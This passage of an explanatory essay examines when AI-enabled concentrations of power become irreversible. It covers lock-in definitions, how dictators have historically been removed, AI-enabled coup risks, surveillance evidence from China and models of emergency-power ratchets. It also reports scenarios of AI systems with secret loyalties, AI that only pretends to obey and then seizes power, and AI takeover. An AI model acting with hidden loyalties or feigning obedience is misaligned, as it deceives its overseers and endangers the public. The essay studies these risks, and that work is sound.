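# When AI-enabled concentrations of power become irreversible, and how long they can still be undone

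## What it means for a concentration of power to be irreversible

Power is concentrated when one person or a small group controls a state, an economy or some other decisive resource, and everyone else can do little to constrain them. The concentration is irreversible when nobody has a realistic chance of taking that control back. In the past, concentrations of power have tended to end because voters, judges, army officers, crowds or foreign armies removed the people at the top, or because old age ended their rule. Researchers now ask whether this will continue, since AI systems could come to do the work of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers have always needed. Suppose that a president stays in office after her term has run out, or that the head of a company gains sole command of the AI systems that run a country's army and tax office. Whether the concentration of power can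 be reversed depends on who can still take that power away, by what means, and until when.

A route of change is any way of removing or constraining a holder of power. Entrenchment happens as changes in institutions, force or technology make a hold on power hard to remove. Lock-in is entrenchment so strong that the arrangement will very probably last for a very long time. The point of no return is the moment after which no available route of change has a realistic chance of success. The window is the time between the start of a concentration of power and that moment.

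### Democracy as removable power

In *From the archives* (1988), the philosopher Karl Popper wrote that political theorists from Plato to Marx had asked who should rule. He wanted to replace that question with the practical one of how to set up the state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. In *On the Theory of Democracy* (1987), an essay for the German magazine Der Spiegel, he concluded that there are only two forms of state, those whose people can remove the government without bloodshed and those whose people cannot. What a state calls itself doesn't determine which form it is. Britain, Denmark and Norway are monarchies whose people can remove the government this way, while the people of the German Democratic Republic could not.

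Popper called dismissal by majority vote a very imperfect procedure, but he thought it the best anyone had invented. His case for it does not depend on voters being wise. The procedure is valuable partly because a government that voters can remove has a strong reason to keep them content, and loses that reason once it knows they can't.

The political scientist Juan Linz described democracy as government pro tempore, meaning that whoever wins an election holds office for a limited period and must then face the voters again. Losers accept defeat more easily when they know when they can compete again. A president who postpones the next election has therefore weakened voters' ability to remove her, even if the country is calm and she is still popular.

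Project Syndicate's *Democracy without democrats* points out that Popper's test doesn't help when the people who lose office are the ones who believe in democracy. Their successors may win an election and then refuse to leave when voted out. One peaceful handover therefore proves little unless the next government can be removed too. Popper answered that no majority, however large, should have the right to abandon the rule of law that makes dismissal possible, but that principle will not restrain a government that has the votes and the police.

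Autocratization is a substantial and sustained decline in democratic institutions and practices. It differs from entrenchment because a government that has weakened the courts and intimidated newspapers for years may still lose an election and leave office.

### Five degrees of reversibility

Popper's division of states into two forms counts as dictatorships both a junta that a general strike could bring down in a week and a regime that only a foreign army could destroy. A finer scale ranks a concentration of power by the mildest means that still has a realistic chance of ending it. The scale's five steps are provisional and don't come from an established index.

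1. Ordinary procedure still works. Voters, a parliamentary majority or a court can end the concentration by steps that people use routinely.
2. Only extraordinary but legal means still work, such as impeachment or a court's annulment of a rigged election.
3. Only mass defiance or force from within still works.
4. Only outside intervention or the ruler's death can end it.
5. No remaining route can end it.

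Popper's dividing line falls roughly between steps 2 and 3. It is not exact because crowds have sometimes driven out a ruler peacefully, though people living under a dictatorship cannot count on that.

There is plenty of historical evidence on step 4. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) lists reasons why past states did not last. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years, when Germany lost the war, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded. The paper also cites a then unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which indicates that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if people did not age. It also cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. These findings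 are compatible, because even if age cuts few dictatorships short, a successor can change the regime's direction when a leader does die in office.

History has no clear case of step 5, and the argument that one is possible rests on AI. Finnveden and colleagues consider a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that it would then be feasible to build an institution that pursues fixed goals for at least millions of years, if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They do not claim that this is likely, and they are more confident that computers could store the goals without error than that AI systems would keep following them.

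*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives three reasons why an AI-enabled concentration would be hard to reverse. If machines do all the economic and military work, people have no labour to withhold and no force to exert, which removes the means of reversal at step 3. A government run by AI systems could preserve a dictator's values after his death, and a single global hegemon would face no outside threat. Together, these two remove the means of reversal at step 4. The essay *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* adds that nobody designed the old protection. It existed because rulers needed soldiers who could refuse orders and officials who could stall, and later generations inherited it.

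Permanent disempowerment does not follow from a concentration of power alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone predicting it must explain why the means of correction would fail. That explanation must cover every means still available.

### Removal, its cost and what comes back

Discussions of reversibility often conflate whether anyone can remove a ruler, what it would take to do so, and how much of the earlier order could return. The end of Nazi rule shows why these questions need separate answers. Foreign armies removed the regime, but it took a world war, and the Weimar Republic that Hitler had destroyed did not come back. West Germans built a new democracy under a new constitution, while East Germans lived under another dictatorship for four decades.

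England after Oliver Cromwell is nearly the opposite case. After the dictator died, the country went back to what Popper calls an older form of legitimacy, the monarchy. But the restored crown did not keep its old position for long. By 1688 James II had provoked a revolution, and Parliament's power then grew steadily under a king and queen whom it had legitimised.

A way to undo a concentration of power may exist but demand too much sacrifice for anyone to try it. If only a civil war would remove a government, many of its opponents will decide to live with it. Restoration can also take much longer than removal. A new government can send the old president home in a day and then spend years dealing with the judges she appointed, the broadcasters her friends bought and the loss of the archives her officials destroyed. Restoration may also require much more than reversing the step that did the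 damage, a property known as hysteresis. Even a concentration that voters could end next month may leave permanent losses, which the five-step scale does not capture because it measures only removal.

### Three ways to date the point of no return

Finnveden and colleagues say that a feature of the world locks in at a given date if its long-run form was notably uncertain before that date and far fewer outcomes have any real probability after it. The probabilities are those of an imagined observer who has seen the histories of millions of similar civilisations but still treats things like the weather as random. Finnveden and colleagues prefer this definition to the philosopher Toby Ord's wording, in which key aspects of the future become "almost impossible to change", because whether change is possible depends on who is supposed to make it. That is hard to specify in a society that contains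 agents built to dislike certain changes. They concede that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and would still listen to an argument.

Lock-in is defined over very long time scales. Finnveden and colleagues use global lock-in of values to mean at least millions of years. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post that calls its own definition a bit vague, settles for centuries, millennia or longer. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, looks for effects about as persistent as extinction. A forty-year dictatorship is not lock-in by any of these standards. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), concentration of power is one path to lock-in, and the same developments may enable both.

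Stead and Hobbs give a more political definition in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, with three components: AI enables an actor to acquire power, the actor uses it to disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched in a self-reinforcing order that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. The actor may acquire power over years, as one laboratory's lead grows, or suddenly, by hacking the systems or seizing them by force. Power may also come through control of hardware, and Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. The disempowerment may be political, economic, military or epistemic (through control over what people know and believe).

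For structural entrenchment they list five mechanisms:

- a leader can rule through loyal AI systems, without a coalition of generals and senior officials;
- automation takes away the leverage that people had as workers, soldiers and administrators;
- a lead in AI reinforces itself until rival countries or companies can no longer mount a challenge;
- AI systems carry the leader's values forward after the leader has gone;
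- society cannot function without the systems.

Stead and Hobbs set no probability or duration and do not specify how many of the five must be in place. Whether a given regime qualifies also depends heavily on how one interprets "meaningfully", so careful readers could disagree.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date that matters is when the people working to prevent a takeover lose the ability to change its course, which may come years before anything visible happens. He was writing about takeover by AI systems, not by human rulers, but the idea applies to both. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to give it safe goals, other developers are about to build their own, and there is no time left to persuade them. In another, AI is good at little except persuasion,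 and it has made politics so tribal that no government will take the danger seriously. Kokotajlo allows that people may lose this influence gradually over several years, and that the loss may have already begun.

An invented case shows how far apart these definitions can land. A newly elected president governs a republic with two strong neighbours.

| Year | What happens | Mildest means that could still remove her |
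|---|---|---|
| 1 | Her office gains sole command of the AI systems that the police and army use. | A vote in parliament (step 1) |
| 3 | Prosecutions break up the opposition. Elections and courts continue, but she can now fix the result of both. | A mutiny or a mass strike (step 3) |
| 5 | She cancels the election. Some units refuse to fire on protesters, and automated units replace them. | A wider mutiny, with poor odds (step 3) |
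| 8 | Neither the army nor the administration needs people any longer. | A foreign army, or her death (step 4) |
| 20 | The neighbours have submitted, and AI systems stand ready to continue her policies after she dies. | None (step 5) |

On Kokotajlo's approach, it was probably too late to stop the takeover in year 3, because the legislators and judges who might have done so had lost their influence. Election campaigning was still going on then, and most newspapers would date the takeover to year 5. Kokotajlo's date depends on whose influence counts, since the army officers kept theirs for some time longer. Stead and Hobbs's components occur at different times: acquisition in year 1, disempowerment by year 5, and structural entrenchment in year 8, or later if one thinks the neighbours could still contest her rule. For Finnveden and colleagues, there is no lock-in before year 20, and perhaps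 not even then if her arrangements are unlikely to survive for very long. Counted from year 1, the window for undoing the takeover lasted two years if it closed in year 3 and nineteen if it closed in year 20.

### Why the date is a judgement of probability

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a "realistic chance". Suppose a well-informed observer in year 3 gives a mutiny a 15% chance of success. Two people who agree on every fact could still disagree about whether the window for reversal is open, because one regards 15% as realistic and the other wants better odds.

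The period matters as much as the threshold. If a regime has a constant chance *h* of falling in any year, its chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At 1% a year, it has about a 37% chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk would have to be about one in ten million. So a regime can be secure enough to outlive everyone who opposes it and still be far from lock-in. It could also reach lock-in in stages. Finnveden and colleagues describe a dominant actor that first secures enough stability for a few decades, then uses those decades to secure a few hundred years, so there may be no sharp point at which lock-in happens.

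People at the time may not be able to tell whether a concentration of power can still be undone. Officers who would refuse an order to shoot have good reason to keep quiet about it, so even the president may not find out until she gives the order. If she falls, her power was evidently still reversible, but her survival would not show that it had become irreversible. Her opponents may have been unlucky, or they may have stayed at home because they believed it was already too late. Anyone who has to decide in year 3 is therefore better served by a probability than by a date. Finnveden and colleagues recommend statements of this sort, for instance that the regime is 50% likely to be very stable already.

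## The routes by which rulers are removed, and what would close each one

Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* counts 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and identifies how 303 of them fell. Regime insiders removed 205 of the 303, a little over two thirds. Popular uprisings brought down 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

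Svolik calls any forced removal by an insider a coup, whether or not soldiers took part, so the 205 coups he counts include Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. He leaves out rulers who died naturally, lost an election or handed over power under the regime's own rules. The counts give each route's share of past removals, not its chance of working in a given year, and they don't show what came next. Protesters drove out the Shah of Iran in 1979 and Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia in 2011, but another autocracy followed in Iran, while Tunisia's elites cooperated in a move towards democracy.

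### Elections, courts and legislatures

An election can remove a government if opponents are free to stand, voters can find out what the government has done, officials count honestly and the loser leaves. Elections therefore depend on journalists, election staff, and police officers who will treat a defeated president as a private citizen. Rulers have long closed this route without AI by jailing rivals or taking over the body that counts the votes.

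AI could also impair voters' judgment. 80,000 Hours worries about AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them, and about influence campaigns tailored to individual legislators, though it is unsure how well such persuasion would work. It adds that technology might change so much between two elections that voting has little influence. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) collects reports of AI-driven manipulation around elections in Bangladesh, Turkey, Brazil and Argentina. These reports are evidence of attempts but don't establish that AI decided a result.

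Judges can annul an order and legislators can impeach the person who gave it, but other people have to carry out their decisions. A ruler can close this route by packing the courts, governing by emergency decree, or replacing the officials who would obey a court. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a scenario in which a popular president installs AI systems throughout the executive branch and has them put his directives first, with minimal checks on legality. Officials resign in protest, but the judiciary lets him proceed. If the courts later ruled against him, there might be nobody in the executive willing to enforce the ruling. In 2026 court orders still pass through human officials, so in most countries the older methods remain the greater threat to this route.

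### Revolt within the elite

Dictators rarely control enough resources to govern alone, so they rule with generals, party officials and business leaders. No independent authority can enforce a bargain between a dictator and these allies, so the allies' only effective protection is the threat to replace the dictator. An ally is likely to act on that threat only if they expect enough others to join.

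Svolik distinguishes contested autocrats, whom allies can still threaten, from established autocrats, who have taken so much power that the threat is no longer credible. A dictator becomes established through a series of power grabs. Allies who are unsure that a rebellion would succeed may let the first grab pass, and they are weaker when the next one comes. Svolik expects few dictators to become established, but says it happens in all kinds of dictatorship. Established autocrats usually leave office for reasons unrelated to their allies. A foreign occupier brought down Saddam Hussein and a popular uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi, while Stalin died of a stroke.

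AI systems that did the work of generals and ministers would help to close the route by which insiders remove a ruler. Davidson and colleagues argue that a ruler with such systems could eventually discard even the people who helped him take power. As of 2026, rulers everywhere still govern through human commanders and ministers, though some have closed this route without AI, through purges.

### Refusal by soldiers and officials

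In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered his security forces to disperse a crowd in Bucharest demanding his resignation. Protests spread across the country, and the army refused to keep using force. Ceaușescu was under arrest within three days. The uprising would probably have failed if the soldiers had kept shooting.

Officials can also refuse orders. Davidson and colleagues cite the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. The next official in line then dismissed the prosecutor. The refusals made the order politically damaging for Nixon but didn't stop it, and a few individuals often can't do more than that.

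Weapons and administrative systems that need almost no people would close this route if they obeyed even the ruler's illegal orders. Seizing power might not take many of them, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Holding a country for years is harder because somebody has to patrol the streets, guard the prisons and collect the taxes. There could therefore be enough automated units to seize power well before there were enough for a ruler to govern without people's cooperation.

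Armies in 2026 still depend on people who can refuse orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that this will be hard to preserve, because commanders will conclude that faster and possibly cheaper AI systems should replace human operators. It says human control has helped avoid nuclear war, and asks whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons could allow the same kind of disobedience. It also suggests that each country might do best to insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons.

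### Three risk factors for AI-enabled coups

Rulers' dependence on other people has exposed dictators to coups. It has also protected democracies from them, because a would-be usurper needs accomplices. Davidson and colleagues identify three ways advanced AI could reduce the need for accomplices. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the top AI companies are best placed to exploit them.

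*Singular loyalty* means that AI systems obey one person or a small group instead of the law or the institution. A commander has to earn and keep soldiers' allegiance, but developers could build an AI workforce to be loyal from the start. Davidson and colleagues don't expect this by default, because systems for the army and government would face heavy scrutiny. Still, leaders have reasons to want obedient systems even if they aren't planning a coup, and a war could cut the scrutiny short. Lawful behavior is also hard to specify, because the president and the courts may disagree in a constitutional crisis about what the law requires, and designers would have to decide in advance whose view the system follows.

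An AI system has a *secret loyalty* if it appears to serve the institution using it but actually advances someone else's interests, most likely those of an executive at the company that built it. A parliament could approve such a system in good faith. In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues judged that it would be very difficult to give a prominent system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, and they expect detection methods to improve. But they worry that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they audit, or too little access to its systems.

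*Exclusive access* means that a few people control AI that is far better than anyone else's at tasks such as strategic planning, persuasion, weapons design and hacking. This could happen if rising costs, faster progress or government centralisation left only one or two leading developers. It could also happen within a single developer, if safety rules kept most employees away from the strongest systems but did not apply to the chief executive.

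Singular loyalties, secret loyalties and exclusive access reinforce one another. Exclusive access, for instance, makes it harder for outsiders to detect a secret loyalty. Davidson and colleagues stress that all three require AI much more advanced than the systems of early 2025, and that singular and secret loyalties matter most once governments and armies have deployed AI widely. AI has improved considerably since then, but wide deployment by governments and armies is a separate step, and legislatures and courts can still set conditions on it.

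If someone did take power this way, having no accomplices would also protect him afterwards. Insiders removed 205 of the rulers in Svolik's data, but no disappointed general would be in a position to remove him.

### Mass protest and the evidence from China

Protesters need to find one another, to believe that others will turn up, and usually to make some of the people guarding the regime hesitate. Surveillance can stop them from finding one another. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of watching a population and supports predictive policing, in which the authorities act against people they expect to cause trouble. The technology has spread through an international market to countries with no authoritarian past.

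As of 2026, AI has narrowed this route more than any other. Russia's Oculus project detects banned text online and monitors the people who share it. OpenAI has banned accounts that used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* reports that the users also drafted promotional material explaining how the tool's results could go to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests abroad.

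It is harder to tell whether such tools reduce protest, and the best evidence comes from facial recognition in China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected 9,267 reports of political unrest from 2014 to 2020, covering protests, demands and threats. They searched about three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from facial-recognition firms, and compared Chinese prefectures (administrative areas below the province) quarter by quarter.

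Beraja and colleagues first asked whether unrest leads the police to buy AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a common unit for how much something varies, police purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Prefectures with more unrest might differ in other ways, so the researchers also used local weather, which affects whether people take to the streets on a day when unrest is occurring elsewhere in China but is unlikely to affect police purchases in other ways. Unrest that they attributed to the weather also led to more purchases, and the estimated effect was larger.

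Testing whether the purchases worked was harder, because the police buy AI where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison could make it look as if AI causes unrest. Beraja and colleagues looked at periods when the weather favoured unrest and asked whether less unrest occurred where the police already had more AI. Having one standard deviation more AI cut the effect of the weather on unrest by a quarter. Where the police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by half. Cameras alone did not reduce it, and neither did AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools, which suggests that the result does not just reflect richer or better-run local governments.

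The evidence for AI on its own is moderately strong. The estimate was significant at the 5% level or only the 10% level, depending on which local conditions Beraja and colleagues controlled for. They also found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI, and that a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs. A government that needs fewer officers on patrol also has fewer people who might refuse an order, so these purchases may narrow two routes to removal.

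The study cannot show that facial recognition keeps the Chinese government in power, because the regime survived throughout the period the data cover. Most of the events were local, and a tool that helps police deter a hundred people may be of little use against a million. People who stay at home may also be just as angry as before. Beraja and colleagues say their findings do not mean that China's stability rests mainly on AI. In Svolik's counts, uprisings and public pressure to democratise account for only about a fifth of exits, so a government that could prevent every protest would still be at risk of removal by insiders.

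### Labour, taxes and foreign pressure

People who cannot vote a ruler out may still be able to strike. The government needs them to run ports and power stations, and it depends on the taxes that they and their employers pay. 80,000 Hours points out that this gives any government a selfish reason to keep its population healthy and reasonably content. That reason would disappear if AI companies supplied most of the government's revenue. Oil states are a rough precedent, because a government that can fund itself from oil has less need to bargain with taxpayers.

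Strikes would keep some force until machines did nearly all essential work, including physical work, because a few thousand electricians can be a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1, but they add that building robots able to match people at every task would take significant technical progress. By their figures, around half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, still pays for human labour, so on that measure workers' leverage is largely intact.

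Foreign governments can try to remove a ruler by imposing sanctions, funding an opposition or invading. They need allies to share the burden and a target that can't retaliate too severely. Nuclear weapons already make it unrealistic to remove some rulers by invasion. AI could extend that protection if it gave one country a decisive military lead or let its economy outgrow all others. Great powers could also close this route by signing a treaty not to interfere within each other's borders.

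No state is close to that position economically, and 80,000 Hours notes that none earns more than a quarter of world GDP. But while a dictator in a small country that imports its AI would remain exposed to foreign pressure, one who seized power in the country with the best AI might face no rival able to act.

### How a regime's half-life changes as routes close

To see how much closing a route helps a ruler, suppose that five routes are open and that each has an independent 2% chance of succeeding in any year (an invented figure). The ruler's chance of staying in power for a year is then 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or about 90.4%. With *k* routes, each with a yearly chance *p*, the ruler's half-life, or the time until the chance of still being in power drops to one half, is ln 2 ÷ (−*k* ln(1 − *p*)) years.

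| Routes open | Chance of removal in a year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Five at 2% | 9.6% | 7 years |
| Four at 2% | 7.8% | 9 years |
| Three at 2% | 5.9% | 11 years |
| Two at 2% | 4.0% | 17 years |
| One at 2% | 2.0% | 34 years |
| One at 0.1% | 0.1% | 693 years |

Closing the first route adds less than two years to the half-life, while closing the fourth adds seventeen. Opponents who watch the early closures may reasonably think that little has changed, because a ruler with three routes still open against him is not much safer than one with five. After the fourth closure, the half-life depends almost entirely on the last route. If the yearly chance of removal by that route falls from 2% to 0.1%, the half-life grows by more than 650 years. A half-life that long makes sense only for an arrangement that outlives the person who set it up.

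A ruler's actual chance of being removed also changes over time. Svolik suggests that leaders in their first year may be easier to remove because they are inexperienced or have a weaker hold on power. If so, the table understates the risk for new rulers and overstates it for long-serving ones.

### When routes depend on one another

The assumption that the five routes are independent is false. A financial crash can bring crowds onto the streets, split the elite and make foreign lenders impatient in the same month. Five routes that all need a crisis give little more protection than one. If they could succeed only in the same crisis years, the yearly chance of removal would be 2% instead of the 9.6% that independence implies, and the half-life would be 34 years even with every route open. If no two routes could succeed in the same year, the half-life would be 6.6 years.

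Closing one route can also close others. Protesters in Bucharest won because soldiers refused to shoot. Courts need police to enforce their rulings, and coup plotters need troops. An army of machines loyal only to the president could close all three routes, leaving only foreign pressure. In the example, her half-life would go from 7 years to 34 in a single step, without the gradual warning the table suggests.

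Closing one route sometimes makes a ruler less secure. A president who cancels an election gives her opponents no reason to wait for the next one, and she may frighten officers who had been content to serve out her term. Suppose that cancelling the election removes a 2% yearly chance of losing office but raises the yearly chance of a successful uprising from 2% to 3.5%, and the chance of a coup by the same amount. The half-life then falls from about 7 years to about 6.

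A dictator who builds a strong secret police to control the public also gives its director the means to depose him. Singular loyalty matters so much because it could remove this long-standing problem. An AI system that watched the population and answered only to the ruler would strengthen him against the public without creating a new rival within his regime.

### Whether AI might spread power or create new dependencies

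Some researchers expect AI to make dictators less secure. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI agents will develop in ways no government can predict or punish, and so may break the law and undermine the regime that deployed them. The paper also argues that automation will leave authoritarian states with growing numbers of redundant and resentful citizens.

The first part of the argument depends on whether developers can make AI reliably obedient, which is still in dispute. Even if they can't, the public may not regain control. Davidson and colleagues consider a coup that someone carries out with AI systems that only pretend to obey, and they expect the systems eventually to take power from the new ruler for themselves. Resentful citizens are a more ordinary threat. If mass unemployment comes while the police and army are still human, protest could become more dangerous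 to rulers than it is today. If it comes after the security forces have been automated, the unemployed will have more reason to revolt but be less able to do so.

Power may also stay dispersed because AI improves less than people expect, laggards catch up quickly, or competition puts strong AI in many hands. 80,000 Hours adds that people who hold power now, including voters and the media in democracies, will fight to keep it. A would-be dictator might also hesitate to rely on AI that could turn on him. Davidson and colleagues report that four groups trained the most expensive AI models between 2000 and 2020, while more than twenty have done so since. They still think the pressures towards concentration are stronger, mainly because the cost of staying at the frontier is rising so fast. Dispersal also carries risks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that powerful capabilities are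 difficult to monitor once many people have them.

A ruler who replaced soldiers and officials with AI would depend instead on chips, data centres, electricity and people or companies able to maintain the systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, which could let foreign governments cut such a ruler off. Suppliers and their governments would hold that leverage, not the people he rules, and they would lose it once he could make the equipment himself.

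## Sudden thresholds and gradual ratchets

The ways people can remove a ruler may close suddenly or gradually. A threshold is a level at which a small further change abruptly moves a system into another lasting state. A ratchet is a series of small steps, each easier to take than to undo. Anyone deciding when to resist needs to know which they face. Near a threshold, a modest effort made in time can prevent the whole change, but the same effort a month later may achieve nothing. With a ratchet, late resistance can still save whatever remains, but more is lost with every delay, and each step seems too small to fight over.

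### A threshold model borrowed from lakes

Phosphorus from fertiliser and sewage feeds algae that turn a clear lake murky. Some of it settles into the mud, which later releases it back into the water, so a lake can stay murky after the pollution stops. Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, modelled this process. In its simplest form, their model is

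dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

For a lake, *x* is the phosphorus in the water, *a* is the inflow, *b* is the rate at which the lake loses phosphorus, and the last term is phosphorus recycled from the mud. For a state, one can read *x* as the ruler's control, *a* as the steady inflow of new power, *b* as the rate at which institutions take power back, and the last term as power gained by using existing power, as when a president who controls the prosecutors uses them to gain control of the broadcasters. This term adds little when control is small, rises steeply at intermediate levels and then levels off.

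This is an illustration borrowed from ecology, and it estimates nothing about real states. Nobody has measured *a*, *b* or *x* for a country.

When *b* is 0.7, control rises and falls smoothly with the inflow *a*. When *b* is 0.52, control stays low until *a* passes about 0.074, then jumps from about 0.31 to about 1.44. It falls back only when *a* drops below about 0.020, so opponents who could have prevented the jump with a slight cut now need to cut the inflow by nearly three quarters. When *b* is 0.45, control that has become high stays high, at about 1.6, even if *a* falls to 0. Opponents would then have to strengthen the institutions or force control down by some other means.

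The model has no jump when *b* is above about 0.65. When *b* is between 0.5 and 0.65, cutting the inflow can reverse a jump, but the inflow has to fall below the level that triggered it. When *b* is below 0.5, cutting the inflow cannot reverse a jump.

Shagawa Lake in Minnesota shows how persistent the real effect can be. A treatment plant built in 1973 cut the phosphorus entering the lake by 80%. According to the Resilience Alliance, a research network, the water still lacked oxygen in 1981 because the sediment kept releasing phosphorus. The political counterpart would be a government that gives up its emergency powers but keeps the judges and broadcasters it used those powers to acquire.

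### Emergencies that leave powers behind

The economic historian Robert Higgs described a ratchet in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the growth of American government. In crises such as the world wars and the Depression, the government took on new tasks and powers. It gave some of them up afterwards, but not enough to return to its earlier path. Higgs thought this was partly because people who had lived with emergency controls came to find them normal. Old laws also remained available. In 1933 President Roosevelt closed the country's banks using the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress had passed for the First World War.

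American voters could still replace their president after each of these crises, so a larger government did not mean an entrenched ruler. Higgs's ratchet matters here because a president who doesn't intend to give up office can use the powers that an earlier president left behind.

Using data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) found in *Autocratization by Decree* that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so if a democracy ordinarily had a hypothetical 4% chance of eroding in a given year, the chance would be 7% under a state of emergency.

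The link doesn't prove that emergencies cause the decline, because governments already sliding towards autocracy may be quicker to declare them. In an earlier edition, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), Lührmann and Rooney put the increase at 59% and called emergencies a potential symptom of a sick democracy as well as a possible accelerator of its decline. The estimates differ between editions, which is a reason not to rely on the exact number.

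The ratchet appears most clearly after an emergency eases. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding*, a brief from a research institute that measures democracy, cites Lührmann and Rooney's finding that leaders often keep emergency provisions in place even then. Counting declared emergencies also misses some of the damage. The Israel Democracy Institute examined five once-stable democracies and found that leaders had also used equivalent powers that were not legally classed as emergency powers, and had presented ordinary measures as urgently necessary.

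### Why courts and voters let small steps pass

*Executive Absolutism* (Howell, Shepsle and Wolton, 2020) models a ratchet that even an independent court whose rulings everyone obeys fails to stop. The model represents an executive's authority over a policy area as a number from 0 to 1. In each period, she and the court see how serious the circumstances are, she claims some new authority, and the court upholds or rejects the claim. If the court upholds it, she keeps that authority for good, and if the court rejects it, her authority is frozen at its earlier level forever.

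The court wants the executive to have limited authority in calm times and more in an emergency. Its loss is the square of the gap between her authority and the level it considers ideal. Suppose that the ideal in a calm year is 0.3, and that an executive who already holds 0.5 claims 0.51. Upholding the claim raises the court's loss that year from 0.040 to 0.044. Rejecting it would leave her stuck at 0.5, even in a war in which the court would want her to have full authority (1). A small enough claim always adds less to the court's loss than this inflexibility would, so the court upholds it. The executive never claims more than the court will accept, and her authority approaches 1.

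This conclusion rests on the strong assumption that the court believes an emergency could occur, however rarely, in which it would accept full executive authority forever in order to deal with it. If the court values each period at 90% of the one before, the worst emergency must be able to raise the court's ideal level of executive authority by more than 10, on a scale where 1 is total authority. With milder emergencies, Howell and colleagues can show only that authority grows to some level, which may fall short of total control.

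They also tried a less strict rule, under which rejecting one claim doesn't rule out smaller ones. The court still gives a little ground every time, but their proof that the executive eventually gains full authority covers only very patient or very impatient executives. Turnover in office stops the growth of executive authority only if incumbents are so unlikely to keep office that they fear leaving the powers to an opponent. Real courts can also reverse their precedents, but the court in the model can't. The model is better evidence for why judges may keep yielding than for where the process ends.

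Time limits are one way to avoid permanent grants of power. Howell and colleagues cite the Roman Republic, where dictators received extraordinary authority to handle a crisis, usually for six months, and then gave it up. This worked for several centuries before Sulla abused it and Julius Caesar made the Senate name him dictator for life.

Voters face a similar trade. *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities* (Luo and Przeworski, 2023) models a government that can use each term in office to make itself harder to vote out. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a review of such models, explains that voters who much prefer the government to its challengers will accept this, because they get better policies now and don't expect to need the power to remove it. A very unpopular government also has a reason to erode democracy, since voters will oppose it whatever it does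 and it can survive only by making elections less fair. Democracy is safe when the competing politicians are neither very attractive nor very unattractive to voters.

Voters in Luo and Przeworski's model know what the government is doing, even though the backsliding happens in small steps. If real voters resemble them, exposing each new abuse will not stop a popular government whose supporters have already accepted the bargain.

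Drawing on sixteen cases, Haggard and Kaufman (2021), in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, put more weight on confusion among opponents, arguing that incremental abuses "divide and disorient oppositions". If some of a president's opponents want a general strike over a new media law and others want to hold off until she does something worse, she may be able to pass both that law and the next one.

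A series of small steps can also contain a threshold. Grillo and colleagues describe a model by Gretchen Helmke and others in which two parties alternate in office and either could tilt elections, for instance by redrawing districts. Each refrains as long as the other does, but after a single breach, both permanently switch to cheating whenever they can. Their restraint lasts only if the parties stand to gain about equally from cheating, and neither stands to gain too much. A technology that helped one party cheat much more effectively than the other could therefore end their restraint.

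Gradual concentrations of power are sometimes reversed. *Why Democracies Survive* reviews the period from 1920 to 2019 and finds that democracies survived backsliding more often than they broke down after it. It attributes this mainly to economic development and competition among parties. A model in which authority only ever grows therefore leaves out much of what happened in those countries.

### Polarization past a tipping point

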